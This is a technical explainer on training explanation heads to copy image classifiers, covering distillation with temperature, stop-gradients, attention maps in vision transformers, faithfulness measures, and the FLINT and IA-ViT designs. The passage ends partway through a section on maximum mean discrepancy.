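# Training an explanation head to copy a classifier: distillation, attention regularisation and faithfulness

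## Classifiers, explanation heads and the meaning of faithfulness

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as horse, cow or car. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody can tell from reading the weights why the network labelled a particular photograph "horse". Researchers who want a reason can analyse the finished network from outside, which is called post-hoc explanation, or they can build in a part that produces the explanation.

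One version of the built-in approach gives the network two output branches. The classifier head produces the label that users see. The explanation head produces a heat map or a short list of concepts, plus its own label, which is trained to match the classifier head's label. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020) built such a pair, called FLINT, in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*. Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023) built one for vision transformers, called IA-ViT, in *Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer*. Both teams wanted faithful explanations, meaning ones that show what the classifier actually used. Whether training can produce such explanations depends on what it rewards.

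### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The bulk of a classifier is its backbone, a stack of layers that turns the picture into features (a list of numbers summarising it). The classifier head, often just one or two simple layers, turns the features into one score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

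$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$. Suppose a photograph of a horse produces logits of 4 for horse, 2 for cow and 0 for car. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

Training usually measures the classifier's error with a loss called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Here the loss is $-\log 0.867 = 0.143$. If the animal had been a cow, the loss would have been 2.143. The training program computes the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many pictures.

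Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, not on which part of the picture produced it. A classifier that recognises horses by their heads can therefore have the same loss as one that recognises them by a watermark.

### Distillation and temperature

The explanation head learns mainly from the classifier head, using a technique that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* for a different purpose, compressing a large network (the teacher) into a small one (the student). They trained the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, because the probabilities of the wrong answers also carry information. In their example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. On handwritten digits,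 a small network made 146 test errors when it learned from the labels alone and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher, which made 67.

The trouble with a confident teacher is that its wrong-answer probabilities sit so close to zero that they barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide all logits, the teacher's and the student's, by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With $p_i^{(T)}$ for the teacher's flattened probabilities and $q_i^{(T)}$ for the student's, the distillation loss is

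$$L_{\text{KD}} = -T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)}$$

Dividing the logits by $T$ also shrinks the gradients by a factor of roughly $T^2$. Multiplying the loss by $T^2$ offsets this, so its balance with the other losses stays steady when the temperature changes.

In the earlier horse photograph example, with the classifier head as teacher and $T = 2$, dividing the teacher's logits of 4, 2 and 0 by $T$ gives 2, 1 and 0. The softmax then gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the car's probability rises from under 2% to 9%. If the explanation head has logits of 2, 2 and 0, it cannot tell horse from cow, and its flattened probabilities are 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155. The sum in the formula is 0.952, and multiplying it by $T^2 = 4$ gives a loss of 3.81.

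If the explanation head matched the teacher exactly, this sum would still be 0.832, which is the teacher's own entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. Only the excess of 0.120 measures disagreement. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which some papers use directly as the loss. Both losses give the same gradient on the explanation head's logits, $T(q_i^{(T)} - p_i^{(T)})$, because the head cannot change the teacher's entropy. Here the gradient is −0.49, +0.36 and +0.13, so a training step raises the head's horse logit and lowers the other two.

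### Which head moves

So far the teacher has been fixed, as it was in the original use of distillation, where it had already finished training. But an explanation head trains alongside its classifier, so training can reduce a loss that compares their outputs by changing either one. With the KL divergence as the loss, the same example gives gradients on the *classifier's* logits of about +0.45 for horse, −0.33 for cow and −0.12 for car. A training step would lower the classifier's horse score and raise its cow score, bringing the two heads closer together by making the classifier less confident in a correct answer.

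A stop-gradient prevents this by treating a quantity as a constant when computing gradients, without changing its value. *CARE* (Wen, Shao and Lei, 2026) applies one to the teacher's logits, so that its distillation loss updates only the student.

The importance of the stop-gradient is clearest in a system without labels. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020) describes a network that learns by matching its own outputs. When the stop-gradient was removed and nothing else was changed, the network produced the same output for every picture, which is the easiest way to match, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.1%, the level of chance. A classifier has some protection against this collapse because a constant output would get most labels wrong and raise the cross-entropy loss, but without the stop-gradient the matching loss still pulls on the classifier.

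When both heads share a backbone, the stop-gradient blocks the route through the classifier head, but the student's own gradient still updates the shared layers and so changes the features that the classifier head receives. *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on training robots, notes the same effect in its own design, where updates to the shared weights keep changing both branches even though the teacher's targets are fixed in the loss. Only a frozen backbone, like the one in CARE, prevents this completely.

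### Attention and the vision transformer

Many explanation heads use attention weights as their heat map. Attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made standard, is a way for each element of a sequence to collect information from the others. The layer computes three vectors for every element: a query, a key and a value. It compares one element's query with every element's key by a dot product, which gives a score for each pair, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The element's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights. Stacking queries, keys and values into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives the whole operation in one line:

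$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax towards putting all the weight on one element, so the division works much like the temperature in distillation. If an element's scaled scores against four others are 2, 1, 0 and 0, its attention weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. A layer usually runs several of these computations in parallel with different learned weights. These are called attention heads, and they are unrelated to the classifier head and the explanation head.

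Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, extended this from text to images with the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats them like words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that encodes where the patch came from. The network also puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no part of the image. In the base version, twelve layers of attention mix the vectors, and the classifier head uses only the final state of the class token.

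This makes the class token's attention weights an obvious candidate for an explanation, because they give one number per patch and are part of the computation that leads to the prediction. But by the last layer, the earlier layers have mixed information from other patches into each patch's vector, so a high weight on a patch does not necessarily mean that the pixels in that square mattered.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

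Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers often conflate. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", while faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the prediction. They worry, for example, that a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending would be worse off with a convincing but inaccurate explanation of the model than with no explanation. They conclude that human opinion should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was right about the model would not need the explanation. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, and they hold built-in explanations to the same tests as post-hoc ones.

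"Reasoning" is a vague term for what a network does, and later definitions of faithfulness replace it with something measurable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls importance scores faithful if they predict, within a stated tolerance, how specified changes to the input affect the output. It also requires that the model's training covered these kinds of changes, since otherwise the test measures the model's response to unfamiliar inputs.

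The other two properties are easier to compute. Localisation is the extent to which the heat map falls inside a region that people have marked as relevant. A common measure is the pointing game, which counts a hit when the map's highest point lies inside the box an annotator drew around the object. Output agreement is how often, or how closely, the two heads give the same prediction. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measure it both ways, as the share of inputs where teacher and student have the same top label and as the average KL divergence between their probabilities. They warn that accurate networks often agree just because they are accurate. Two unrelated networks that are right on 75% and 95% of inputs must agree on at least 70% of them.

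Parekh and colleagues and Stanton and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean output agreement, while other papers use it as a synonym for faithfulness. This double meaning hides a substantial assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that output agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if two models make the same predictions exactly when they reason in the same way. They state this as an assumption that the field relies on, and they do not defend it.

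A real classifier shows how much the four properties can differ. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a model that was excellent at finding horses in a standard photo collection. Its heat maps concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text naming the photo's source. The model had learned to use this text. Cutting it out greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse.

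Suppose an explanation head is attached to that classifier, and the input is a photo of a horse jumping a hurdle, with a tag in the corner. The classifier answers "horse" based on the tag alone, and annotators have drawn a box around the horse. Each row of the table describes an explanation that has one of four properties and lacks the other three.

| Explanation head's own label | Where its heat map lies | The only property it has |
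|---|---|---|
| Cow | On the source tag | Faithfulness |
| Cow | On the hurdle, outside the box, which strikes people as a sensible clue | Plausibility |
| Cow | On specks of grass between the horse's legs, inside the box | Localisation |
| Horse | On an empty patch of sky | Output agreement |

In the first row, the map correctly shows what the classifier used, even though the head gets the label wrong. The last row matters most for explanation heads, because a distillation loss could be at its minimum in that case.

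These separations also appear when researchers train for one property and measure another. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, made pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts in them, such as a coloured square in one corner that usually matched the class. They then trained classifiers with losses that push the heat map onto the garment. The share of the map inside the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer helped rose by at most 1.6 points on average, and faithfulness improved in some settings and fell in others. Some classifiers trained without these losses had highly faithful maps, which lay on the coloured square. The pictures are synthetic, so the effects may differ in size on photographs, but the researchers knew where a faithful map should point because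 they had planted the shortcut.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the usual measures of a heat map's faithfulness in *RISE*. They objected to localisation as a test, using an example much like the horse. If a classifier recognises a car by the road under it, a map that correctly highlights the road gets a bad localisation score. They proposed changing the picture and recording the classifier's confidence instead. For the deletion score, one removes pixels from most to least important according to the map and plots the confidence in the predicted class. If the map is right, the confidence drops early, so a small area under the curve is good. For the insertion score, one starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

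Suppose an image has four patches, with the tag in one, the horse's head in another, and grass and sky in the other two. The classifier's confidence in "horse" is 0.1 with everything removed. The tag adds 0.6, the head adds 0.2, and grass and sky add nothing, so the complete picture scores 0.9. One heat map has the attention weights from earlier: 0.61 on the tag, 0.22 on the head and 0.08 on each of the others. A second, more plausible map ranks the head first and the tag last. The table gives the confidence after each step, and the area under the curve is calculated using straight lines between steps.

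| Heat map | Score | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag first | Deletion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Head first | Deletion | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Tag first | Insertion | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Head first | Insertion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

The tag-first map does better on both scores, as it should. Real evaluations follow the same procedure with more steps (Wen and colleagues use 50). *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that the results depend on choices such as what replaces the removed pixels.

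The two scores agree here because each patch adds a fixed amount. Suppose instead that the tag alone or the head alone is enough for full confidence. Adding the tag to an empty picture then raises the confidence to 0.9, so the tag is important by insertion. Deleting it from the complete picture changes nothing, so it is unimportant by deletion. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that a closely related pair of measures, one that keeps only the chosen features and one that removes them, can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" leaves open which comparisons count, and that anyone using a measure has to justify that choice for the purpose at hand. They don't conclude from the disagreement that one of the measures must be wrong.

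### The combined loss

A typical explanation head trains under a sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{KD}}\, L_{\text{KD}} + \lambda_{\text{att}}\, L_{\text{att}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier head's prediction and the true label. $L_{\text{KD}}$ is the distillation loss from the classifier head to the explanation head. $L_{\text{att}}$ is an attention regulariser, such as a penalty on the difference between the explanation head's attention map and the backbone's. The designer picks the two weights, written as $\lambda$s. IA-ViT has all three terms and balances them with a single number. FLINT has the first two and replaces the third with penalties that keep its explanations short and varied.

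The cross-entropy term is meant only to keep the classifier accurate while the other terms alter the shared layers. The designers expect much more from distillation. Qiang and colleagues expect an explanation head that reproduces the classifier's predictions to also give explanations that fit them, which is an application of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumption. Parekh and colleagues add an architectural reason, that an interpreter built on the classifier's own hidden layers should stay faithful to it. Two heads can still both predict "horse" while one relies on the tag and the other on the sky, and the designers hope the attention term will rule this out by making their attention maps alike.

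## FLINT: an interpreter trained alongside the classifier

FLINT's closest predecessor had no second head at all. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, built a classifier called SENN, whose score for each class is a sum of concepts multiplied by coefficients:

$$f(x) = \sum_j \theta_j(x)\, h_j(x)$$

For a picture $x$, $h_j(x)$ measures how strongly concept $j$ is present, and $\theta_j(x)$ measures how much it counts towards the class. This looks like an ordinary linear model, except that a neural network computes new coefficients for every picture. The coefficients could otherwise differ wildly between two nearly identical pictures, so SENN's training loss includes a penalty that makes them behave like those of a true linear model near each picture. The concepts and coefficients that explain the prediction also produce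 it, so there is no second model whose output could differ from the classifier's.

The drawback is that the classifier has to take this form. Parekh and colleagues wanted to avoid trading accuracy for interpretability, so they left the classifier network unrestricted and trained an explanation head alongside it.

### From hidden layers to attributes

The explanation head takes its input from one or two of the classifier's later hidden layers. A small network of about three layers turns their outputs into a short list of non-negative numbers. Each number is the activation of one attribute, a pattern that the head has learned to detect. The head has 24 to 36 attributes in the main experiments. A linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class, and a softmax turns the sums into probabilities. The weights are the same for every picture, unlike SENN's coefficients.

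Nobody specifies in advance what each attribute should detect, so someone has to work it out afterwards. The researchers find the three training pictures of a class that activate an attribute most. They then adjust the pixels of a dimmed copy of each picture to increase the activation, which brings out the pattern the attribute detects. One attribute trained on sketches responded to similar strokes in the ears and mouth of a dog and the mane of a lion. Another, trained on photographs, responded mainly to the wheels of cars and trucks.

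To explain a prediction, FLINT gives each attribute a relevance score. Its contribution to the predicted class is its activation times its weight, and its relevance is that contribution divided by the largest contribution in absolute value. Suppose the explanation head has four attributes and predicts "horse":

| Attribute | Activation | Weight for horse | Contribution | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
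| Horse's head | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Source tag | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Grass | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Wheels | 0.5 | −1.8 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the explanation would list the horse's head and the tag. It would leave out grass, which is the most active attribute but barely affects the answer. Averaging these scores over all pictures that get the same label shows which attributes matter for the class.

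The contributions add up to 5.1, the explanation head's logit for "horse", so the scores exactly describe the explanation head's last step. Whether they also describe the classifier depends on how similarly the classifier and the explanation head work, and only the training losses can make them similar.

### The losses

The total loss is the classifier's cross-entropy plus three weighted terms:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta L_{\text{of}} + \gamma L_{\text{if}} + \delta L_{\text{cd}}$$

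The output fidelity loss, $L_{\text{of}}$, penalises differences between the two heads' predictions. The input fidelity loss, $L_{\text{if}}$, is the squared error of a decoder, a further network that reconstructs the input image from the attributes alone. When the researchers left out $L_{\text{if}}$, most attributes no longer showed any consistent pattern in the images that activated them.

The "cd" in $L_{\text{cd}}$ stands for conciseness and diversity. Each explanation should list few attributes, but different pictures should use different ones. FLINT applies a softmax to the attribute activations and computes the entropy of the result, which is low when one attribute dominates. Training lowers this entropy for each picture and raises the entropy of the average activations over a batch of pictures. If, for example, there are three attributes and each of three pictures activates one attribute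 at a strength of 3, the entropy for each picture is 0.37. The entropy of the average is also 0.37 if all three pictures activate the same attribute, but it is 1.10, the maximum, if each activates a different one, so the loss is lower in the second case. FLINT also needs a penalty on the size of the activations, because entropy does not limit how large they grow.

Using all the losses from the start often made training fail. The researchers therefore used only the cross-entropy and reconstruction losses for the first two passes over the data, then added output fidelity in the third pass and the conciseness and diversity term in the fourth.

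The losses also work against each other. When the researchers set $\beta$ too high, each attribute became exclusive to one class and only one was active for any picture. The explanation for "horse" is then that the horse attribute is on, which is no more informative than the label. The same thing happened when the explanation head took its input from the classifier's last convolutional block (convolutional layers scan a picture with small learned filters). But layers near the output give the best output agreement, so raising agreement can risk making the explanation uninformative. On sketches, agreement was 78.0% with the 9th convolutional layer as input, 85.6% with the 13th and 96.0% with the 16th.

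### Who copies whom

Write $p$ for the classifier head's probabilities and $q$ for the explanation head's. The usual distillation loss, with the classifier as teacher, is $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$. Parekh and colleagues print theirs the other way round:

$$L_{\text{of}} = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

Taken literally, this makes the explanation head's output the target and the classifier's output the estimate, so the explanation head's output acts as a second set of labels for the classifier. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used for MNIST, the classifier's ideal output is a mixture of two thirds the true label and one third the explanation head's output.

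For the earlier horse photograph, the classifier gives horse, cow and car probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The explanation head cannot tell horse from cow and gives 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. Cross-entropy alone has a gradient of −0.13 on the classifier's horse logit, so it would raise the logit. The output-fidelity loss has a gradient of +0.40, or +0.20 after weighting by $\beta = 0.5$. The sum is +0.07, so the training step lowers the logit and makes the classifier less confident in a correct answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for the sketches, the sum is −0.09 and the step raises the logit.

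The swap also changes what the explanation head learns. For a fixed classifier, the printed loss is lowest when the head puts all its probability on the classifier's top class. In this example, the loss is 0.14 if the head gives "horse" a probability of 1, and 0.44 if it copies the classifier's probabilities exactly. The head would learn the classifier's label but lose the information in the probabilities of the other classes.

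The formula may be a slip. The text around it says only that the two outputs should be close, and *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on a system for sound by some of the same researchers, gives the classifier's output as the target. But correcting the order would not make the copying one-way, because FLINT's published training procedure has no stop-gradient and minimises the total loss over all the weights, including the classifier's. Training changes both heads under either formula, and the reconstruction and conciseness terms also change the shared layers.

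Joint training isn't necessarily bad for faithfulness, because the explanation is meant to describe the trained classifier, and a classifier that has adapted to its explanation head may be easier to describe. But it makes output agreement harder to interpret, since some of the agreement could come from the classifier changing to match the explanation head. FLINT also has a post-hoc version, which trains the classifier first, then freezes it and trains only the explanation head. This version reached agreement of 98.6% on MNIST, 92.8% on FashionMNIST, 89.1% on CIFAR10 and 90.5% on QuickDraw. Joint training did clearly better only on CIFAR10, by about four points, and there the two versions also used different values of $\beta$. An explanation head therefore seems able to reach most of the agreement without the classifier adapting to it.

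### Accuracy and output agreement

The main experiments use four collections of small pictures with ten classes each: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) and quick sketches (QuickDraw). Parekh and colleagues report these averages over four runs, in percent:

| Dataset | Same classifier trained alone | FLINT's classifier head | FLINT's explanation head | SENN | Output agreement in FLINT |
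|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.4 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 84.2 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR10 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 77.8 | 93.2 |
| QuickDraw | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 90.8 |

Adding the explanation head barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. On MNIST, the explanation head and the classifier agree on 98.7% of pictures, but this is weak evidence of copying because any two models with their accuracies must agree on at least 97.2%. On CIFAR10, they agree on 93.2%, and the minimum is 68.5%. The classifier is wrong on 15.5% of CIFAR10 pictures and the two disagree on only 6.8%, so they must make the same mistake on at least 8.7%. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers that the two are linked, although the layers they have in common could account for some of these mistakes.

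The researchers also compare FLINT with two methods that explain a classifier from outside. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around each picture, agreed with the classifier on 31.5% of CIFAR10 pictures. VIBI, which trains a single separate network to approximate the classifier, agreed on 65.5%. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because FLINT's explanation head has access to the classifier's hidden layers.

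FLINT's classifier is much more accurate than SENN's on CIFAR10 and FashionMNIST and about as accurate on the other two datasets. *Q-SENN* (2023), which describes a later variant of SENN, also says the original lacked accuracy and did not extend to complex datasets beyond MNIST. FLINT trains faster too, taking 1,548 seconds on CIFAR10 compared with SENN's 10,210, because SENN's stability penalty requires an extra gradient computation. FLINT's explanations list fewer attributes than SENN's, about 2.6 per image on CIFAR10 with a relevance threshold of 0.2.

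To test whether the attributes matter, the researchers shuffled the attribute values within each picture and measured how much accuracy fell. FLINT's explanation head lost between 74 and 88 points, which left it near the 10% expected from guessing. SENN lost 0.5 points on MNIST and 0.3 on QuickDraw. SENN's coefficients, like its concept values, depend on the picture, and on those datasets they apparently carried almost the whole prediction, whatever the concept values were. So using a single network did not guarantee that SENN's predictions depended on the concepts in its explanations. The test shows that FLINT's explanation head relies on its attributes, but it does not involve the classifier head.

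Twenty people judged whether written descriptions matched the visualised patterns of ten attributes from QuickDraw. The researchers wrote the descriptions and deliberately made four of them wrong. Participants agreed with the correct descriptions 77.5% of the time and rejected the wrong ones 83.7% of the time. Most participants had postgraduate training in computing or a related field, so other users might find the patterns harder to read. The study measures whether people can recognise an attribute's pattern, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

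### When the two heads disagree

FLINT's definition of an explanation assumes that the classifier and the explanation head predict the same class. On QuickDraw, which had the lowest agreement of the four datasets, they differ on about one sketch in eleven. The explanation head ranked the classifier's answer among its top two classes for 94.7% of sketches and its top three for 96.9%. The researchers consider a disagreement acceptable to some extent when the classifier's answer ranks near the top, since the attributes may still account for that answer even though another class scored slightly higher.

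The worst cases are the 141 test sketches (0.7%) where the classifier is right and its answer is not in the explanation head's top three. For the apple class, the researchers examined three sketches that only the classifier got right. None looked like an apple, and all three were outliers by a statistical measure of how central a picture is to its class. The researchers suggest that disagreement could be used to flag unreliable predictions, but they leave this for later work.

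Disagreement between the two heads is an awkward warning sign because the explanation fails where the classifier's method is least obvious. In these cases the classifier was correct, and it had learned something about odd sketches that the explanation head could not express. Disagreement also can't reveal when both heads output "horse" for different reasons.

### Faithfulness and the successors

Parekh and colleagues concede that, even with shared hidden layers, "a complete faithfulness cannot be guaranteed" because the two models differ in their last part. In the larger networks, the explanation head takes its input from before the classifier's final convolutional block, so it never receives that block's output. If the shared layers contain information about both the source tag and the horse's head, the classifier's last block can use the tag while the explanation head builds its attributes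 from the horse.

The FLINT paper also proposes letting the explanation head make the final decision when faithfulness is the main goal. The original classifier head then serves only to train useful hidden layers. In the paper's experiments, this would have lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 3.7 points. CARE later used a similar approach.

*Listen to Interpret*, a successor to FLINT, explained a frozen classifier but replaced the learned decoder with a fixed dictionary of sound patterns. This let users listen to an explanation and let researchers remove the supposedly important sounds and test the classifier again. In a later successor, *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2023) trained both parts jointly and let the explanation head make the prediction. They regard faithfulness as "ensured by-design" in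 that version and consider measuring it much less important, but SENN's result on shuffled concepts is a reason to keep measuring it.

*Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) did measure it. Its system, VisCoIN, freezes the classifier, takes the prediction from the explanation head, and uses a pretrained image generator as the decoder. The paper tests an explanation by setting its most relevant attributes to zero, regenerating the picture, and recording how far the explanation head's confidence falls. The table gives the median fall in probability after removing every attribute with relevance above 0.1, alongside the result of removing random attributes.

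| Pictures | Random attributes | FLINT | VisCoIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, young or old | 0.030 | 0.254 | 0.267 |
| 200 bird species | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.251 |
| 196 car models | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.161 |

FLINT does well on faces, but on birds and cars its supposedly relevant attributes matter less than random ones. The test favours VisCoIN, though, because it depends on each system's decoder, and FLINT's produces much less realistic pictures. If the explanation head already fails to recognise the bird in the redrawn picture, removing attributes can't lower its confidence much. VisCoIN is also trained to redraw pictures so that the classifier labels them like the originals. The scores may therefore understate how much FLINT's explanation head relies on its attributes. They also cover only that head, and don't test whether FLINT's separate classifier head uses the same information.

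## IA-ViT: distillation and attention matching in a vision transformer

FLINT's two heads share hidden layers, but no term in its loss encourages them to rely on the same parts of the image. IA-ViT adds such a term. Qiang and colleagues also feed the explanation head the final vectors of the image patches, which a standard vision transformer leaves unused because its classifier head takes only the class token as input.

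Qiang and colleagues chose these vectors because the vectors seem to contain much of the same information as the class token. In the 2023 version of their paper, they compared predictions from the class token with predictions from the patches on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The top class was the same for 95% of the pictures, but the ranking of the next few classes matched less well. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.79 for the top two classes and 0.42 for the top five.

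Other vision transformers can behave very differently. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied trained classifier heads to single patch vectors and checked whether patches on the object scored higher for the object's class than patches on the background. For several versions of ViT-B/16, the architecture that IA-ViT uses, the object patches scored higher in about 98% of pictures. They did so in only 6.4% for a ViT-B/16 trained with a different optimisation method and 1.4% for DeiT-S/16, a small transformer, even though both of these models also classify accurately. Schaffer and colleagues point out that in most such classifiers the training loss has no effect on the last layer's patch vectors. IA-ViT's training loss does affect them, because the explanation head takes them as input.

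### One picture through the network

IA-ViT enlarges each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 patches. Its backbone, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. For each picture, the backbone outputs 197 vectors of 768 numbers, one for the class token and one for each patch.

The class token's vector goes to the classifier head, which consists of two fully connected layers and a softmax. This head's prediction is the model's answer.

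The explanation head first passes the 196 patch vectors through a self-attention layer with one attention head. This layer computes a 196 by 196 matrix of attention weights $A$ and outputs a new vector for each patch, $S = AV$, where $V$ contains the values. Two fully connected layers and a softmax turn these vectors into the explanation head's own prediction. The explanation is a heat map of the attention weights, drawn over the picture.

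Qiang and colleagues don't say how they turn the 196 by 196 table into a map with one number per patch. A natural way would be to average the weight each patch receives from all the others.

The map also leaves out the last part of the explanation head's computation, in which the fully connected layers turn the new vectors into class scores. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, show why this matters in a simpler design for medical images. Their classifier gives every patch a weight, averages the patch vectors under those weights, and applies one linear layer. The contribution of patch $i$ to class $c$ is then

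$$a_{i,c} = \alpha_i\, W_c^{\top} e_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the patch's weight, $e_i$ its final vector and $W_c$ the linear layer's weights for the class. If a patch has a weight of 0.6 and $W_c^{\top} e_i$ is −1 for "horse", the patch counts against "horse" by 0.6. A map of the weights alone would show it as important evidence, with no sign of which way it counts. IA-ViT's maps have the same limitation.

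Qiang and colleagues argue that training will make the attention weights point to the useful patches anyway. They state that the layer's output can't be larger than its values, $\|S\| \le \|V\|$, and that it reaches this limit only when the weights line up with the discriminative features in $V$. The bound isn't true in general. If only one patch has a non-zero value vector and all 196 patches put their full weight on it, the output contains 196 copies of that vector, and the output's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 14 times the norm of $V$. None of IA-ViT's losses rewards a large output, which is a more serious problem for the argument. Distillation rewards any output that leads to the classifier's probabilities, whatever its size.

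### Three losses and one weight

The total loss is

$$L = \beta L_{\text{CE}} + (1-\beta)\,(L_{\text{KD}} + L_{\text{reg}})$$

The first two losses are the cross-entropy and distillation losses described earlier, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is the attention regulariser. The researchers tuned both $\beta$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the distillation temperature for each dataset. Lowering $\beta$ gives more weight to both distillation and the regulariser, and less to the cross-entropy.

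The explanation head learns its predictions from the classifier head's probabilities, not from the true labels. The backbone receives gradients from all three losses. The paper doesn't mention a stop-gradient, so the distillation loss can presumably change the classifier head too, as in FLINT.

The distillation formula in the paper has an oddity. With $p$ for the classifier head's probabilities, $q$ for the explanation head's and $T$ for the temperature, the loss for one picture is

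$$L_{\text{KD}} = -T^2 \sum_i \frac{p_i}{T} \log \frac{q_i}{T} = -T \sum_i p_i \log q_i + T \log T$$

This formula divides the probabilities by the temperature, whereas standard distillation divides the logits before the softmax. Because the $p_i$ sum to one, it reduces to the ordinary loss multiplied by $T$, plus a constant. The temperature therefore only increases the weight of the distillation loss, without flattening the probabilities.

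For the earlier horse photograph with $T = 2$, standard distillation gave gradients of −0.49, +0.36 and +0.13 on the explanation head's logits for horse, cow and car. The printed formula gives −0.80, +0.70 and +0.10. These gradients are larger overall, but the one for car, the least likely answer, is smaller, so the explanation head learns less from the probabilities the classifier gives to unlikely classes. The formula may be a mistake, since the text describes scaling the logits. The difference would matter less on two of the four datasets, which have only two classes. With only one wrong class, the classifier's probabilities add only its level of confidence to the label.

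### Maximum mean discrepancy

The regulariser compares attention maps using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. Comparing the samples' averages isn't enough, because two distributions can have the same average and different spreads. MMD therefore compares the averages of many functions of the data and takes the largest difference:

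$$\text{MMD} = \sup_{f \in F} \big( \mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}[f(y)] \big)$$

Here $x$ comes from one distribution, $y$ from the other, and $F$ is the set of allowed functions. A function such as $f(x) = x$ detects a difference in averages, and $f(x) = x^2$ can detect a difference in spread. $F$ has to be rich enough to reveal any difference between distributions, but restricted enough that a sample of reasonable size gives a good estimate.

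Gretton and colleagues build the set from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. IA-ViT uses the Gaussian kernel:

$$K(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

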